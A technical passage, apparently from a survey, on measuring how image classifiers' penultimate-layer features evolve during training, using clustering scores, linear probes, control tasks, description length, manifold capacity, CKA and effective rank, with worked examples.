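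Separate training runs gave nearly the same AMI at each layer, but their clusters often contained different images. In the example of eight frogs and trucks, one run might group frogs 1, 2 and 3 with truck 1, while another groups frogs 1, 2 and 4 with truck 2. Each clustering has an ARI of 0.125 with the classes, but their ARI with each other is −0.17, which is worse than chance. In Nguyen and Kornblith's experiment, agreement between runs was low in most layers but high in the last few layers of networks trained on the shuffled hierarchy, where the clusters also matched the subclasses best. More than one training run is therefore needed to support a claim that a network forms a particular subgroup.

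*Fine-grained Classes and How to Find Them* (2024) treats recovering fine classes from coarse labels as a separate task. It assumes that the number of fine classes is known or can be estimated, but finding that number is often the hard part.

### Density peaks across the layers of a trained network

Doimo and colleagues tracked clusters across the layers of a single, fully trained ResNet-152. They used 90,000 ImageNet training images, 300 from each of 300 classes, and located the density peaks at successive layers.

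The raw images formed two main peaks, roughly the light pictures and the dark ones. By layer 34 there was only a single peak. At layer 97 there were two large peaks again, one mostly animals and the other mostly artifacts, and at layer 142 they still held 97% of the images. They then broke up into groups of related classes and finally into single classes. The neighbour-label share, measured on 30 neighbours, rose from 0.10 at layer 142 to 0.72 in the last few layers.

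*An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, Doimo's later thesis, gives values for both the neighbours and the clusters:

| Layer of ResNet-152 | Neighbour-label share | ARI with the 300 classes |
|---|---|---|
| 145 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| 148 | 0.5 | 0.12 |
| 151 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 153 (class scores) | 0.83 | 0.6 |

Neighbouring images became more likely to share a class before density-peak clustering could separate the classes. This method needs a sparser region around a class to separate it, and that region may not exist even when half of an image's neighbours share its class.

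In a ResNet-152 trained on CIFAR-10, the neighbour-label share rose more gradually with depth than it did on ImageNet. Doimo and colleagues attribute the sharp rise on ImageNet to the difficulty of the task. They clustered training images, so held-out images could form less distinct clusters.

### Density peaks during training

The thesis also clustered the same kind of sample at several checkpoints during a ResNet-152's 90 epochs of training on ImageNet. It used only the outputs of the last layer, which are the class scores, so the results describe the penultimate-layer features only indirectly.

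The untrained network had 57 peaks. There were 137 at epoch 2 and 394 at the end of training, for 300 classes. The sizes of the clusters changed as well:

| Share of images in clusters of | Before training | Epoch 13 | Epoch 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10,000 images | 67% | 0% | 0% |
| 500 to 10,000 | 21% | 54% | 21% |
| 20 to 500 | 4% | 33% | 75% |
| Fewer than 20 | 8% | 10% | 4% |

The share of an image's neighbours with the same label rose mostly before epoch 13, whereas the ARI with the 300 classes rose at a roughly constant rate throughout training, to 0.45. After one epoch, 90% of an image's neighbours were on the same side of the division between animals and objects. The ARI for that division stayed low because the images were spread over too many clusters, so the ARI alone would not have revealed the division.

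### How clustering fails, and how to notice

Distances between points become more similar when features vary independently in many directions. For normally distributed points with equal spread in every direction, the standard deviation of the distance between two points is 52% of the mean distance in two dimensions and 3% in 512. Density estimates are affected most, because density depends on distance raised to the power of the dimension. A 1% error in distance changes the estimate by about 10% in ten dimensions and about 160-fold in 512. Doimo and colleagues therefore used the intrinsic dimension, which is much smaller than the number of features.

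One sign of trouble is hubs, which are images that are among the nearest neighbours of very many others. With 30 neighbours per image, an image appears in 30 neighbour lists on average. At layer 34 of the trained ResNet-152, one image appeared in 75,663 of the 90,000 lists. The hubs were mostly very simple pictures, such as a blob on a plain background. Counting how often each image appears takes little extra work once the neighbours are known. If there are strong hubs, it helps to check whether the same clusters appear when only the directions with the most variance are kept.

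The contingency table shows when the number of clusters is wrong. If k is too small, a cluster contains two or more whole classes, so purity is low and inverse purity is high. If k is too large, a class spreads over several clusters, so purity is high and inverse purity is low. Algorithms that set the number of clusters automatically can also get it wrong. In the thesis, one way of estimating density gave 4 peaks for raw ImageNet images and another gave 49, though most of the 49 contained only a few images.

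It is easy to check whether a k-means result depends on its random start. If ten starts give different sums of squares, or if the ARI between their clusterings is well below 1, a single run is unreliable. Ward clustering always gives the same result for the same images, which can make it look more stable than it is. Clustering several random subsets and comparing the results on the images they share is a fairer test of stability.

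The hardest failure to recognize occurs when the algorithm works correctly but the classes are not clusters. *A Critical Note on the Evaluation of Clustering Algorithms* (2019) illustrates this with artificial data. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (2025) describes a dataset of human activities with six labels but only about three groups. One activity was fairly well separated, two others were mixed together, and the remaining three were mixed with each other.

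Nguyen and Kornblith cite a medical case in which the extra clusters were the important finding. Researchers applied k-means to the features of a network trained on chest X-rays. Within the collapsed-lung class, they found a large cluster of patients who already had a chest drain, a treatment for the condition. A network that only detects the drain has no diagnostic value, and an accuracy figure for the whole class would not reveal that the network was relying on it.

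The typical signs are clusters that stay the same from one start to the next, have a high silhouette and still match the labels poorly at every k. In CIFAR-10 this could happen early in training. If the features formed two perfect clusters, one of the six animal classes and one of the four vehicle classes, the ARI with the ten labels would be only 0.19 and the purity 0.2. Against the two superclasses, both scores would be 1. Lippitt and colleagues describe a hierarchical version of the ARI that also equals 1 whenever one grouping subdivides the other. Its denominator uses the smaller of the two pair counts instead of their average. Reporting it alongside the ordinary ARI would distinguish an early checkpoint with two orderly groups from one with ten disorderly ones.

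## Training probes on frozen features

To test whether a linear boundary can separate the classes, researchers freeze the network and train a new linear classifier on its features. This test can detect separable classes that a clustering algorithm misses. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced the name "probes" for these classifiers in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, first posted in 2016. They compared probes to thermometers because a probe measures one layer without changing the network.

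Later layers can make information about the label easier for a simple classifier to use, but they cannot contain more of it than the image does, since they compute everything from the image. When Alain and Bengio probed a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the probe after the first block misclassified 94% of validation images, and the probe after the last block misclassified 31%. They suggest that training makes the classes linearly separable in the last layer because the head requires it, and that separability in earlier layers is a by-product.

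### Fitting a probe at every checkpoint

For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a probe has the same form as the classifier head, with 512 weights and one constant per class. A careful version of the procedure is:

1. Before training the network, set aside 10,000 of the 50,000 training images for the probe.
2. Load a checkpoint and extract the features of these images and of the 10,000 test images, without updating the network.
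3. Fit a linear classifier to the features of the set-aside images, using cross-entropy and weight decay.
4. Measure its accuracy on the test images.
5. Repeat with a new probe at every checkpoint, using the same images, weight decay and stopping rule.

Training probes is much faster if the features are saved first. Alain and Bengio could pass about 100 images per second through their ResNet-50, but could read saved features for about 6,000 images per second from disk.

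Setting images aside for the probe leaves the network with a fifth less training data, so many researchers fit the probe to the network's own training images instead. Late in training, the features of those images may have collapsed while the features of new images have not. In that case, the probe learns its boundaries from features that are more tightly clustered than the ones it has to classify. Fitting one probe to training images and another to held-out images at a few late checkpoints would show how much this matters.

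A probe's accuracy on the images used to fit it can be misleading. A result by Thomas Cover implies that, for 2N points in general position in N dimensions, a linear boundary through the origin can separate half of all possible two-way labellings. A probe with 512 features and 1,024 images therefore has a 50% chance of perfectly fitting labels assigned by coin flip. This problem shrinks as the number of images grows. With 10,000 images, a least-squares probe would fit only about 59% of such random labels, and its accuracy on test images would be 50%.

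A linear probe's loss has no suboptimal local minima, so its starting weights should hardly matter if it trains for long enough. Fröhlich and colleagues found that changing the seed, batch size or learning rate made little difference to their results. However, their probes took longer to converge at early checkpoints than at late ones, so stopping every probe after the same small number of steps could make early features look worse than they are. Training each probe until its loss stops falling is safer.

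Weight decay causes a similar problem if the features change size, because smaller features need larger weights to produce the same scores, and larger weights are penalized more. Rescaling the features to the same root-mean-square length at every checkpoint removes this effect. The strength of the weight decay should be chosen using a further split of the set-aside images, never the test images.

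### The head, the neighbours and an old probe

The network's own head is also a linear classifier on the same features, but it trains while those features change at every step, whereas a probe trains on fixed features. If the probe is more accurate than the head, the features support better predictions than the network is making.

Fröhlich and colleagues found such a gap early in the training of a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes. The network later caught up. They also trained probes on the network's predicted labels instead of the true ones, which made the probes imitate the network's current behaviour. After one epoch, these probes favoured the same few dominant classes as the network, such as "sea" and "possum", but probes trained on the true labels did not. This suggests that the features could already support less biased predictions and that the bias came largely from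 the head.

A nearest-neighbour probe gives each test image the most common label among, say, its ten nearest set-aside images. It needs no training and, like the neighbour-label share, works when a class consists of separate groups. But it relies on distances, which depend most on the directions with the most variance, even if those directions are unrelated to the classes. A linear probe can give such directions a weight of zero.

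Reusing one fixed probe across checkpoints measures how far the features have drifted since the probe was trained. Suppose two classes lie at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) at epoch 10, and a probe separates them by the sign of the first coordinate. By epoch 20 the features have rotated by 90 degrees, so the classes lie at (0, 1) and (0, −1). The old probe now gives both classes a score of zero, but a new probe still separates them perfectly, so no information about the classes has been lost.

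### Why a probe can succeed while clusters are loose

Suppose four images of class A have features (1, 0), (1, 10), (1, 20) and (1, 30), and four images of class B have features (−1, 0), (−1, 10), (−1, 20) and (−1, 30). The classes form two vertical columns. A vertical line between them separates the classes without error, yet every image's nearest neighbour belongs to the other class, because the nearest image of the other class is 2 away and the nearest of the same class is 10 away. K-means with two clusters puts the four lower images in one cluster and the four upper images in the other.

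Now suppose that training shrinks the second coordinate twentyfold, so the heights become 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5:

| | Tall columns | Short columns |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Nearest neighbour has the same label | 0% | 100% |
| Adjusted Rand index of k-means | −0.17 | 1 |
| Trace ratio (within-class / between-class) | 125 | 0.31 |

Every measure except the linear probe has changed. In the tall columns, the direction that separates the classes carries only 0.8% of the total variance. A linear boundary can still separate them because it requires only a small margin, and spread parallel to the boundary has no effect. A probe can reach its maximum accuracy long before the features form clusters, so a flat probe curve does not mean the features have stopped changing.

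Strong weight decay makes a probe less able to use low-variance directions, because they require large weights. If the weights start at zero, the first training step moves each class's weights towards the mean feature vector of that class minus the overall mean. A heavily penalized probe stays close to these directions, so it behaves more like a classifier that compares features with class means than like the best possible linear classifier. Two studies that use different weight decay can therefore report different accuracies for the same features.

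### Manifold capacity

A linear probe looks for the best boundary. Manifold capacity measures how easily boundaries can be found in general, and it can keep changing after the probe has reached its ceiling. Chou, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, proposed it as a measure of how much a network has learned about its task. ("Manifold" here just means the cloud of features belonging to one class.)

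Capacity can be calculated with a simulation that projects the features onto a random n-dimensional subspace, randomly assigns each class to one of two sides, and checks whether a linear boundary separates the two sides. The simulation repeats this many times for different values of n. The critical dimension is roughly the smallest n at which separation succeeds at least half the time, and capacity is the number of classes divided by the critical dimension. If ten classes need 50 dimensions, the capacity is 0.2. If each class had shrunk to a single point in general position, Cover's result implies that about five dimensions would be enough, for a capacity of 2.

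A two-dimensional example from Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, shows why this differs from probe accuracy. Two normally distributed classes have means (μ, 0) and (−μ, 0), with standard deviations σ₁ horizontally and σ₂ vertically. The best linear boundary is vertical and has accuracy Φ(μ/σ₁), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, whatever the value of σ₂. If we project the points onto a line at angle θ to the horizontal, the best accuracy is

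Φ( μ|cos θ| / √(σ₁² cos² θ + σ₂² sin² θ) ),

which does depend on σ₂. With μ = 1 and σ₁ = 0.5, averaging over all angles gives:

| Vertical standard deviation | Best boundary | Average over random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 97.7% | 96% |
| 0.5 | 97.7% | 86% |
| 5 | 97.7% | 63% |

The 2025 study also gives an approximate formula for capacity, (1 + 1/R²)/D, where R is the radius of a class cloud divided by its centre's distance from the origin, and D is the cloud's effective number of dimensions. With R = 1 and D = 10, the capacity is 0.2. Halving the radius raises it to 0.5, and halving the dimension raises it to 0.4. Small clouds and low-dimensional clouds can therefore have the same capacity, so it is useful to report R and D as well.

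Capacity depends on how many images represent each class, so it is comparable across checkpoints only if each uses the same number. *Two Speeds of Learning* calculates capacity for two classes at a time, using 30 random images per class. These 60 points are separable in 512 dimensions whatever their labels, so separability in the full space is not evidence of class structure. We would expect a critical dimension of about 30 if the features were unrelated to the labels, and about 1 if each class had shrunk to a point.

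### Probe accuracy and capacity during training

Fröhlich and colleagues used probes to build GRAPHIC, a method that turns the confusions between classes into a graph. They trained the ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 for 71 epochs and fitted probes to four of its layers every five epochs. They also trained a vision transformer for 1,000 epochs and fitted probes to five of its 12 blocks every ten epochs. They trained each probe on 80% of the network's training images, then tested it on the other 20% and on validation images that the network had not been trained on.

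In the ResNet-50, probe accuracy rose at all four layers and then levelled off. The last two layers ended up almost equal, so the final stage of the network added little linear separability. In the vision transformer, accuracy improved steadily in the later blocks but rose and then fell in the early ones. The same pattern appeared in versions with four and eight blocks, and on a second dataset with 200 classes, so it seems fairly solid for this kind of transformer. However, it is no reason to expect a decline in the penultimate layer of a ResNet.

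Chou, Le and colleagues measured capacity on test images. When they trained VGG-11, a smaller relative of VGG-16, on CIFAR-10, accuracy levelled off quickly but the geometry of the features kept changing. The class clouds first became more compact, then more aligned with one another. They then moved apart as this alignment decreased, and finally settled as their centres became still less aligned.

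Training features more can make them less useful for other tasks. In the same study, a scale factor controlled how strongly the networks changed their features while learning CIFAR-10. When the researchers trained probes to classify CIFAR-100 images from these features, probe accuracy improved as the features changed more, peaked, and then dropped sharply at the strongest setting. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 did not show the same drop, so a probe for the original ten classes would not have revealed it. The drop coincided with larger class clouds in VGG-11 and with clouds that spread in more dimensions in ResNet-18.

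### When the features and the head learn at different speeds

*Two Speeds of Learning* uses probes to separate improvement in the features from adjustment of the head, since accuracy reflects both. In one experiment, the researchers trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs without weight decay and saved 200 checkpoints at roughly logarithmic intervals. They gave 0%, 10% or 20% of the training images a random wrong label.

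With wrong labels in the training set, test accuracy rose, fell and then rose again. Probe accuracy on the correct labels stayed above the network's own accuracy for both training and test images. While test accuracy was falling, probe accuracy levelled off and the critical dimension rose. So the head was using the features poorly, and the features were becoming harder to separate. Neither pattern appeared when all labels were correct.

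If a probe trains on correct labels but the head trained on partly wrong ones, part of the gap between them may come from the probe's better labels rather than from its frozen features. A second probe trained on the same partly wrong labels as the head would separate the two effects.

The study also examined grokking, in which a network fits its training set early but test accuracy rises only much later. In small networks trained on three mathematical tasks, such as modular addition, about 5% to 50% of the total fall in the critical dimension for test examples happened before test accuracy began to rise, so the features were already improving by then.

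By contrast, the features got worse in a reported case of grokking on handwritten digits, where the network trained on only 1,000 images and started from unusually large weights. Probe accuracy fell and the critical dimension increased before test accuracy rose. Test accuracy eventually reached about 80%, although a support vector machine, an older type of classifier, can reach nearly 98% on the same task. With ordinary starting weights and more images, neither the decline in the features nor the late rise in test accuracy occurred. The two cases have similar accuracy curves, so telling them apart requires measuring the features.

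Two checkpoints can have the same final probe accuracy even if a new head would learn much faster from one of them. *Two Speeds of Learning* derives the initial learning speed for squared error, starting from zero weights. With centred features and equally large classes, the initial rate at which the loss falls simplifies to tr(Σ_B)/C, the between-class variation divided by the number of classes. The study divides by the overall size of the features before comparing checkpoints.

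### Control tasks

A probe learns from labels, so its accuracy could reflect its own training more than the features. This objection comes mainly from research on language models. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) tested it with probes that identify parts of speech from the features of ELMo, an early language model. The control task assigns each distinct word a random part of speech, which stays the same wherever the word occurs. For example, "dog" might always be labeled a verb. Knowing grammar doesn't help with this task, so a probe has to recognize each word and memorize its label.

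They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe gained 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 on the control task, so its extra capacity went almost entirely into memorization. This is a good reason to start with linear probes. Training on fewer examples and adding weight decay could also improve selectivity, but dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not reliably improve it.

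Control tasks need some adjustment for images because photographs do not repeat as words do. If every image had its own random label, accuracy on new images would be 10% for any probe. One solution is to take several random crops of each image, give them all the same random label, train the probe on some of the crops, and test it on the others. High accuracy would mean the probe can recognize individual photographs and memorize their labels.

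Another design can test for a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies two controls to a language model in which a hidden state's position partly predicts its label. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, and the other shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. To adapt the second control to image features, one could sort the images into perhaps 50 groups by average colour and shuffle the class labels within each group. A probe trained on the shuffled labels can still learn that blue images are often ships, but nothing else about ships. If a probe trained on the real labels does better, the difference is evidence of class information beyond average colour.

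Selectivity is harder to interpret when the features change. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 points) than on the first (26.0). They suggest this is because individual words are easier to recognize from the first layer. Something similar should happen during neural collapse. As the features of different frog photographs become alike, a probe can no longer tell the photographs apart, so its accuracy on the crop task falls. This loss of detail would raise the probe's selectivity even if it got no better at recognizing frogs.

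Researchers also disagree about what a control task measures. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that random labels create an unnatural task that is best solved by pure memorization. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can solve the control task. Its method reached 74.48% on a control task, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but other tests in the paper pointed to the opposite conclusion. Control tasks are still a standard check, and the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents them as a baseline for probe accuracy.

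### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measured how much effort a probe needs as well as how accurate it becomes. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the features of a set of images, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. If the features make the labels easy to predict, she can send a short message.

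In the simpler of their two methods, the online code, Alice sends the labels in blocks. The first block has no probe to help, so each label costs log₂ K bits for K classes. Alice and Bob then train identical probes on the labels sent so far and use them to encode the next block. A label to which the probe gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits. The total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(label | features, earlier labels),

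where t₁ is the size of the first block and the sum covers all later labels.

With 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, the blocks could end after 10, 20, 40, 80, 160, 320, 625, 1,250, 2,500, 5,000 and 10,000 images. Giving all ten classes equal probability takes 3.32 bits per label, or 33,219 bits in total. If the probe at one checkpoint assigns equal probabilities for the first 100 images and then gives every correct label a probability of 0.9, the total is about 1,840 bits. If the probe at another checkpoint needs 5,000 images to reach the same level, the total is about 17,370 bits. The two probes have the same final accuracy, but the first checkpoint's features make the classes much easier to learn.

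Description length should still be useful after probe accuracy has levelled off. If each class has collapsed to a point, a few labelled images are enough to identify all ten classes, so the code should keep getting shorter as the classes tighten. Memorizing labels does not shorten the code. If every image had an independent random label, the earlier labels would not help predict the later ones, and no probe could beat guessing on average.

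Voita and Titov tested the method on Hewitt and Liang's tasks with a large nonlinear probe. On ELMo's lowest layer, accuracy was 96.3% for the random labels and 93.7% for the real ones. The online code gave the opposite and more sensible ranking, as it was shorter for the real labels (173 kilobits) than for the random ones (302 kilobits). Across ten versions of the probe, accuracy was higher for the random labels in eight, but the description length was always shorter for the real labels.

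Description length also separated trained from untrained features more clearly than accuracy did. On another part-of-speech dataset, a probe reached 97.8% accuracy with a trained ELMo layer and 95.7% when the layers above the word embeddings had random weights, while the description lengths were 192 and 294 kilobits. For image checkpoints, the untrained baseline therefore needs a description length as well as an accuracy.

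Voita and Titov's other method, the variational code, counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights. It agreed with the online code in their language experiments, but they note that it compressed much worse than the online code in earlier work on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. The online code is therefore the safer choice for image features. It also works with an ordinary probe, though it requires training about ten probes per checkpoint.

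Code length depends on the type of probe, its weight decay and the order of the images, so comparisons are informative mainly under identical settings. A nonlinear probe might find a short code for features that a linear probe cannot separate, and neither result is the only correct one. The linear result is more relevant to the penultimate layer because the network's head is also linear, but the head may not use the same directions as the probe.

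## Comparing checkpoints and drawing features in two dimensions

NC1, clustering scores and probes each describe one checkpoint at a time. To measure how far the features moved between two checkpoints, or to check whether two training runs ended with the same features, you have to compare two sets of vectors directly, and simply subtracting one set from the other doesn't work.

### Why coordinates do not match between runs

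The order of the 512 features is arbitrary. Feature 7 may respond to wheels in one run, and feature 300 in another. Swapping two features, along with the head's weights for them, leaves the predictions unchanged. Two runs can also spread the same information over different mixtures of features. A linear head can undo any rotation, so two clouds of points that differ only by a rotation support the same linear classifiers. Within one run, feature 7 is the same unit at every checkpoint, but its role can change.

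Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, argued for a score that ignores rotation, reflection and overall size, but not every invertible linear transformation. Such a transformation can stretch a direction with negligible variance until it matches the largest one. The large directions carry information, because the first two were similar from one random start to another in their CIFAR-10 networks. Also, when there are at least as many features as images, a score that ignores all invertible linear transformations generally gives the same value for any two networks.

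### Linear centred kernel alignment

Their preferred score is linear centred kernel alignment, or CKA. Let X hold the features at one checkpoint, with one row per image and the overall mean subtracted, and let Y hold the features of the same images at another checkpoint. Then

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. There is an equivalent way to calculate it. For each checkpoint, make a table of the inner products between all pairs of images. CKA is the cosine between the two tables, treated as long vectors. Rotating the features leaves every inner product unchanged, so it leaves CKA unchanged too.

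Suppose that two features of four images develop like this:

| Image | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frog on grass | (1, 2) | (2, 1) | (2, 0) |
| Frog on concrete | (1, −2) | (2, −1) | (2, 0) |
| Truck on grass | (−1, 2) | (−2, 1) | (−2, 0) |
| Truck on concrete | (−1, −2) | (−2, −1) | (−2, 0) |

Early on, the background matters more than the class. Later the class matters more, and finally only the class remains. For the early and middle checkpoints, YᵀX has two non-zero entries, both 8, so the numerator is 128. XᵀX has entries 4 and 16, YᵀY has 16 and 4, and both have length √272. CKA is therefore 128/272, or 0.47. All the pairs together give a similarity matrix:

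| | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 1 | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Middle | 0.47 | 1 | 0.97 |
| Late | 0.24 | 0.97 | 1 |

If we ignore which image each point represents, the early and middle clouds are the same four points up to a quarter turn. CKA distinguishes them because it depends on which image is at each point. But it barely detects the last step, in which each class collapsed to a point.

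Kornblith and colleagues tested CKA by training ten copies of a ten-layer network on CIFAR-10 from different random starts. For each layer in one copy, they looked for the most similar layer in another, which ought to be the layer at the same depth. Linear CKA identified the correct layer 99.3% of the time, linear regression 45.4%, and several methods based on canonical correlation at most 15.1%.

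Two of their networks shared about ten directions in the penultimate layer, the same as the number of classes. Neural collapse would explain much of this overlap. If two networks have fully collapsed on the same training images, their tables of inner products are identical up to scale, so their CKA is exactly 1, whatever their earlier layers compute. High similarity between two penultimate layers late in training may therefore mean only that both networks learned the same ten labels.

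### Blocks in the similarity matrix

With 31 checkpoints, the matrix has 31 rows and columns, and researchers usually draw it as a heatmap. Steady drift in the features produces a bright band along the diagonal that fades on both sides. If the features settle, change quickly and settle again, the heatmap shows bright square blocks, and the boundary between two blocks shows when the change happened. In the small matrix above, the middle and late checkpoints form a block.

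Checkpoint spacing affects this picture. On a roughly logarithmic schedule, neighbouring late checkpoints are many epochs apart, so a dip between them could come from the longer gap. Cutting the learning rate could also create a boundary.

Sharon and Dar (2024), in *How Does Perfect Fitting Affect Representation Learning?*, applied this method to very long training runs. They trained ResNet-18 and a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs, mostly with Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight. They kept the learning rate constant, so learning-rate cuts cannot explain the blocks. They compared each layer with itself at hundreds of epochs, using 2,048 test images.

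In the vision transformer, new blocks began at around epoch 1,000, when the network first fitted its training set perfectly. Fainter blocks began near the same point in the deep layers of ResNet-18. The revised version distinguishes three phases of training, including one in which the network memorizes atypical images and a final one in which it fits the training set perfectly. The phases were clearer in vision transformers than in ResNets, and clearer under SGD, which uses one step size for all weights, than under Adam.

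Those contrasts are only suggestive, because Sharon and Dar identified the blocks by eye, generally from one network per setting, and their SGD runs also used higher learning rates than their Adam runs. They also counted the separate regions that a probe's decisions form on flat slices through the space of images, and the results give the contrasts some support. The number of regions rose in the vision transformer's intermediate and deep layers during memorization and then stabilized, but it hardly changed in ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

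The deeper layers of ResNet-18 changed more than the first layer, especially when 20% of the training labels were wrong. With the wrong labels, test error fell, rose and fell again as training continued, a pattern called epoch-wise double descent. It arose in the last stage, the only one whose linear probe had a clear double descent in its own test error. With correct labels, neither the network nor the probes showed double descent.

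They also calculated how often the probes from two epochs gave the same label to points on 500 planes, each passing through three training images. This agreement score supported the CKA result that deep layers change more when double descent occurs. It is a useful check on CKA because it depends on the decisions the features support, whereas CKA depends on the features' directions of largest variance.

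### Following effective rank

A simpler approach is to calculate one number at each checkpoint and plot it. Gowda and Mittal (2026), in *Representations Have Trajectories*, did this with two measures of how many directions the features use. Both start from the singular values σ₁, σ₂, … of the feature matrix, which measure its size in each direction, from largest to smallest:

stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

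effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ = σᵢ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …).

At the middle checkpoint in the example, the singular values are 4 and 2. The stable rank is 20/16, or 1.25, and the effective rank is 1.89. Yadav's effective dimension, which uses squared variances, is 1.47. The early checkpoint has the same three values even though it groups the images by background, because rank measures how many directions the features use, not what those directions represent.

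Most of the study's evidence comes from 4,084 small regression networks, each trained on 32 artificial examples. Gowda and Mittal sorted the runs by whether the lowest stable rank among the layers stayed above 1.5, fell below 1.5 and recovered, or stayed low. They then looked for the same patterns in 306 CIFAR-10 models: fully connected networks, plain convolutional networks, vision transformers and six ResNets. The ResNets finished with effective ranks between 11.6 and 14.5, and none collapsed to a single direction.

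One plain convolutional network shows why a single measure of rank is not enough:

| Epoch | Test accuracy | Lowest stable rank | Lowest effective rank | Mean effective rank over layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.9% | 1.19 | 13.5 | 165.9 |
| 10 | 47.6% | 1.21 | 14.2 | 88.3 |
| 50 | 83.5% | 1.13 | 19.8 | 53.4 |
| 100 | 86.5% | 1.11 | 18.3 | 44.8 |
| 300 | 90.4% | 1.05 | 10.4 | 33.1 |

This network's features look almost one-dimensional throughout if judged by stable rank alone, yet the network classifies well. A large shared mean might explain this, since the formulas do not subtract it. Centring the features before computing stable rank would test this explanation.

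Of the 192 plain convolutional networks, 41 had both ranks close to 1, and all 41 stayed at chance accuracy. A rank-one representation can still separate classes, contrary to what Gowda and Mittal argue. For example, if a single feature t is 0, 1 and 2 for three classes, a linear head with the scores 0, 2t − 1 and 4t − 4 classifies all three correctly. Failed training seems a better explanation for the chance accuracy. In the regression networks, rank-one runs were already rank one after the first step, so they had failed to leave that state rather than collapsed into it during training. Another 18 of the convolutional networks kept a high stable rank but still learned nothing, because their gradients had vanished.

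### What can distort a CKA score

CKA weights each direction by its variance, so a few high-variance directions can determine the result. In the tall columns example used earlier to explain probes, the direction separating the two classes carried 0.8% of the variance. Deleting that direction would cut a linear probe's accuracy from 100% to 50%, but CKA between the features before and after the deletion would be 0.99997.

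A few images can also dominate CKA. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) calculated how CKA between two identical sets of points changes when some points in one set move far away. If the point that moves is a single image whose feature vector has average length, CKA falls to about √D/(n − 1), where n is the number of images and D is the effective dimension. With 10,000 images and D = 9, moving one image far enough reduces CKA from 1 to 0.0003.

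Moving a whole class has a similar effect, even if it makes the classes easier to separate. For example, if the means of two equally large classes account for 10% of the variance in features with an effective dimension of 25, CKA with the original features falls towards 0.5 as the classes move apart. A drop in CKA between checkpoints can therefore come from growing class separation alone.

In real networks, a few images can dominate comparisons between layers. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, studied blocks in heatmaps that compare the layers of one network with each other. In very deep or wide networks, a small group of images with the same background colour produced these blocks. The colour was blue in one run and white in another. Excluding the 10% most dominant images removed the blocks in all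 three ResNet-164 runs they examined, and excluding 1% was enough in one run. The blocks appeared early in training, but the dominant images kept changing.

The same check works for a checkpoint matrix, which can be recalculated without the images that lie furthest along the first principal component, the direction with the most variance. Another option is to remove the component itself, which greatly weakened the layer blocks in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020). If a boundary between epochs disappears, it came from a small group of images or from one direction.

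CKA also has a baseline above zero, which is its average when the images in one set of features are shuffled. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) gives this baseline as √(D₁D₂)/(n − 1), where n is the number of images and D₁ and D₂ are the effective dimensions of the two sets of features, measured on the sample. For features spread evenly over 512 directions, the baseline is 0.34 with 1,000 images and 0.05 with 10,000. For ten collapsed classes, it is below 0.01 even with 1,000 images, so the baseline can change during training. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) points out that CKA approaches 1 when features greatly outnumber images.

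A debiased version of CKA averages exactly zero when the images are shuffled, but it can still be biased when the features are related. *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) proves that no unbiased estimator of CKA exists and proposes a distance that does have an unbiased estimator. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) offers a correction that works for any similarity score. It shuffles the images many times, sets every score below a high percentile of the shuffled scores to zero, and rescales the rest so that perfect similarity remains 1. For a checkpoint matrix, the debiased version with several thousand images is probably enough.

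*Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (Soares, Gawade and colleagues, 2026) replaces inner products with rankings. Its triplet index is the share of image triplets (A, B, C) for which both sets of features agree on whether A is closer to B or to C. Unrelated features score about 0.5 for any number of images or dimensions. When the researchers moved 2% of a vision transformer's CIFAR-10 features progressively farther away, CKA fell almost to zero. The triplet index cannot fall below about 0.94 in that test because 94% of triplets contain no displaced image.

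In their training run, the index rose from about 0.5 to 1 as checkpoints approached the final one. It levelled off at a lower value when checkpoints were compared with a final network trained from another seed. Because the index is based on rankings, it can miss collapse. If well-separated classes all shrink by the same factor, most comparisons keep their order, so the index could stay near 1 while NC1 falls a hundredfold.

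### What PCA, t-SNE and UMAP preserve

A heatmap cannot show which classes moved. For that, researchers usually draw each image as a point in two dimensions.
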